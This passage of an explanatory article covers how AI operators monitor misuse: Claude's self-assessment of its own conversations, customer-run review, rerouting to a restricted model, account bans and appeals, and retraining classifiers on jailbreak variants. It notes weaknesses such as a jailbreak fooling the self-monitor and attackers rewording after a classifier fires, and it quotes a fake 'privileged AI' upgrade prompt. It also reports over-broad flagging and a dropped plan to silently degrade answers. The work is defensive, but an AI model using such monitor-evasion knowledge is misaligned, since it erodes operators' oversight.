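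Review also lets strangers see conversations that may be private. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards leaves the review to the customer's own security team, which reports back to Anthropic. The customer stores the conversations and controls the encryption keys. According to Abdullahi, Anthropic receives information about the alarms but can't access the prompts and answers. This should work well when a company's AI agent goes wrong or an employee misuses it. It works less well if the people running the company are the attackers, because they would be reviewing their own conversations.

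### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, what priority it should have for human review and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation. The user doesn't see any of this.

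Self-assessment is not strictly a canary classifier, because the main model does the checking. But it has a similar purpose, and its output includes most of the information needed for triage.

The method needs little extra computation because the server reuses its stored calculations for the conversation. Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a Bangladeshi newspaper report, says that a check takes ten extra tokens and adds less than 2% to computing costs. Ten tokens are too few for a full assessment with an explanation, so the figure presumably applies to conversations that Claude considers harmless.

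On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger, more expensive classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The reported false-positive rate was 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, not whether the conversations were actually harmful. A harmful conversation that both miss doesn't lower the 78%, and one that only self-assessment catches may count as a false positive.

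A false-positive rate of 1% would be high for a blocking filter, which would wrongly refuse about 10,000 conversations in every million. By comparison, Anthropic's cascade with a probe refused about 500 queries per million. Self-assessment also runs after Claude has answered, so it is usually too late to stop that answer. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes it as passive monitoring that doesn't block anything itself. Anthropic still relies on its real-time classifiers for blocking.

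Self-assessment adds the ability to judge the whole conversation, including the answer, without a fixed list of harms. Prothom Alo reports that Claude detected 90% of fraud and cyberattack threats in a test, even though the researchers had left examples of them out of the training data. Zhang and colleagues say the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. They also expect it to improve as the models do.

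According to Prothom Alo, self-assessment identified more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse in August 2026 that were linked to a single customer, and Anthropic reported them to the authorities. Handling each incident as a separate alarm would overwhelm a review team, but the team can group them by customer into one urgent case. Acting on that case could prevent many more incidents.

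Self-assessment has an obvious weakness, since the same model both responds to the user and judges the conversation. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that a jailbreak that persuades the model to help may also persuade it that the conversation is harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment can miss harmful activity, especially when users try to evade it. Zhang and colleagues present self-assessment as an additional layer of protection, and O'Shei also expects operators to keep independent controls.

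### Acting on the request

An operator who believes an alarm has four main responses. They differ in what harm they can still prevent and in what happens when the alarm is wrong.

| Response | What it can prevent | What a false alarm does |
|---|---|---|
| Block the request | The answer, if the alarm arrives in time | Leaves the user without an answer |
| Pass it to a more restricted model | Help from the most capable model | Gives the user a weaker answer |
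| Limit or close the account | More attempts from that account | Takes away the user's access |
| Retrain the detector | Similar attempts by anyone | May cause more false alarms on similar prompts |

Blocking is the simplest response and makes sense when even a partial answer would be dangerous. At a precision of 1.2%, though, the operator needs a second check or a much higher threshold before blocking.

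Anthropic uses a more restricted model to answer some requests to Claude Fable 5. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's description. When a classifier detects a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train another model), Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the system tells the user. The security company Contrast Security relays Anthropic's figure that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That would still be up to 50,000 sessions per million, far more than most operators could reasonably block.

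A weaker answer is easier for users to accept than no answer. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* was switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The commenter said that the work was still very good and that they would not have noticed the switch without the message about it.

Anthropic had planned to degrade some answers without telling users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the plan applied to people asking for help with training advanced language models. Critics said it would make the model hard to trust and could interfere with research in the public interest. Anthropic quickly dropped the plan in favor of openly switching to Opus 4.8. Telling users lets them notice and report mistakes, but attackers also learn when they have set off a classifier, which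 can help them reword the next attempt.

The restricted model has to be safer against the particular kind of attack. It makes sense to send a question about dangerous biology to a less knowledgeable model, but sending a suspected prompt injection to a weaker model could make things worse, because weaker models are often easier to hijack. For an injection, it may be better to keep the same model and remove its access to email, files and other tools.

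### Acting on the account

If a user keeps sending harmful prompts, blocking them one at a time gives the user unlimited chances to find one that works. An operator can also slow the account down, warn the user, or suspend or close the account. Anthropic (2026) reports these figures for January to June 2026.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 42,000 |

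About one in nine or ten appeals succeeded. The overturned bans equal only 0.4% of all bans, but this may understate the rate of mistaken bans, because many wrongly banned people may never have appealed. The total also includes bans for reasons unrelated to harmful prompts, such as using the service from an unsupported region. Still, tens of thousands of people lost access by mistake, at least for a while.

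Many false alarms have understandable causes. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) gives examples of harmless prompts that monitors flagged. One asks for a three-step plan to "assassinate procrastination". Another asks about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science, but wraps the question in a fake system upgrade addressed to a "privileged AI". The Hawking prompt looks like a jailbreak, so it might deserve a closer look, but neither prompt is a good reason to ban a user.

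Security professionals have a more serious problem, since their ordinary work resembles a crime. Anthropic notes that developing an exploit or moving from one computer to another inside a network can be part of a legitimate security test. Whether the work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and in what circumstances, and a prompt may not show either. The company still prohibits some techniques that defenders regularly use, such as data exfiltration, because they can do great harm. An operator that can verify a customer's identity and permissions can, for example, give approved testers a different threshold.

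A business customer may have thousands of users behind one account. Closing the account because of one of them would cut off everyone else. It is often better to ask the business to identify the user, unless the business itself seems to be responsible.

The consequences are greatest when an operator reports someone to the authorities. Anthropic reports flagged child sexual abuse material and related information to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation, according to its *CSAM Detection and Reporting* (2026). Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares digital fingerprints of files with those of known material, and 2,018 came from a classifier that finds new material. A match with a known file is usually much stronger evidence than a classifier's score, so a report based on a score needs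 more careful review.

An operator may report text to the police as well as images. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*, citing The Verge, says that in September 2026 the company gave police a customer's chat messages. She faces up to 15 years in prison under a Florida law on written threats. Protos doesn't say how Anthropic found the messages, so the case isn't evidence about any particular classifier, but it shows that a lot can depend on what an operator stores and how carefully someone reads it.

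Self-assessment doesn't collect additional data, according to Business Today, but Anthropic may retain flagged conversations for an investigation. If only 1.2% of alarms were true, as in the earlier example, nearly 99% of the retained conversations would be harmless. The operator would store about 210,000 harmless conversations in 30 days. Deleting flagged conversations soon after review would therefore protect many more ordinary users than attackers.

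### Changing the detector

An attack that gets past the primary classifier can become a training example, but one example is not much to learn from, so the operator needs variations on it. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues had a language model generate many similar jailbreaks from each observed example, then fine-tuned a classifier on them. After the classifier was trained this way from one example of each attack strategy, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for similar attacks and more than 15 for attacks that differed more from the examples. These results come from a benchmark in which every example was an actual attack.

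On a live service, most alarms are false. In the earlier example, the flagged prompts include 84 harmless ones for each attack, so training the classifier to treat every flagged prompt as harmful would make it worse. Operators should label a prompt harmful only after a reviewer or a reliable second check has confirmed it. They can use the rejected alarms as harmless training examples.

Training only on alarms also leaves out the harmful prompts that both classifiers miss. Leong recommends sending a sample of prompts with low canary scores to human reviewers. Finding rare attacks this way takes many samples, but self-assessment can help by flagging conversations that other classifiers missed. Zhang and colleagues say self-assessment has already helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

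Sometimes the rules need to change as well as the examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company started with a very broad biology classifier so that it could release the model weeks or months earlier. It then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. The broad classifier protected against misuse in the meantime, but it made the model less useful to people with harmless biology questions.

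Retraining can conflict with privacy. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic promises not to train on customers' data, so it can't add their flagged prompts to a training set. A customer could describe the attack in general terms, and the developer could write new examples of it. This would keep the original conversation private but might lose the details that made the attack work.

An operator can also replace the canary from time to time, so that attackers have less chance to learn to evade it. Leong has not tested this with classifiers. Each replacement or retrained version needs a new threshold and another test on old attacks, because training a classifier to catch a new jailbreak may make it worse at recognising earlier ones.
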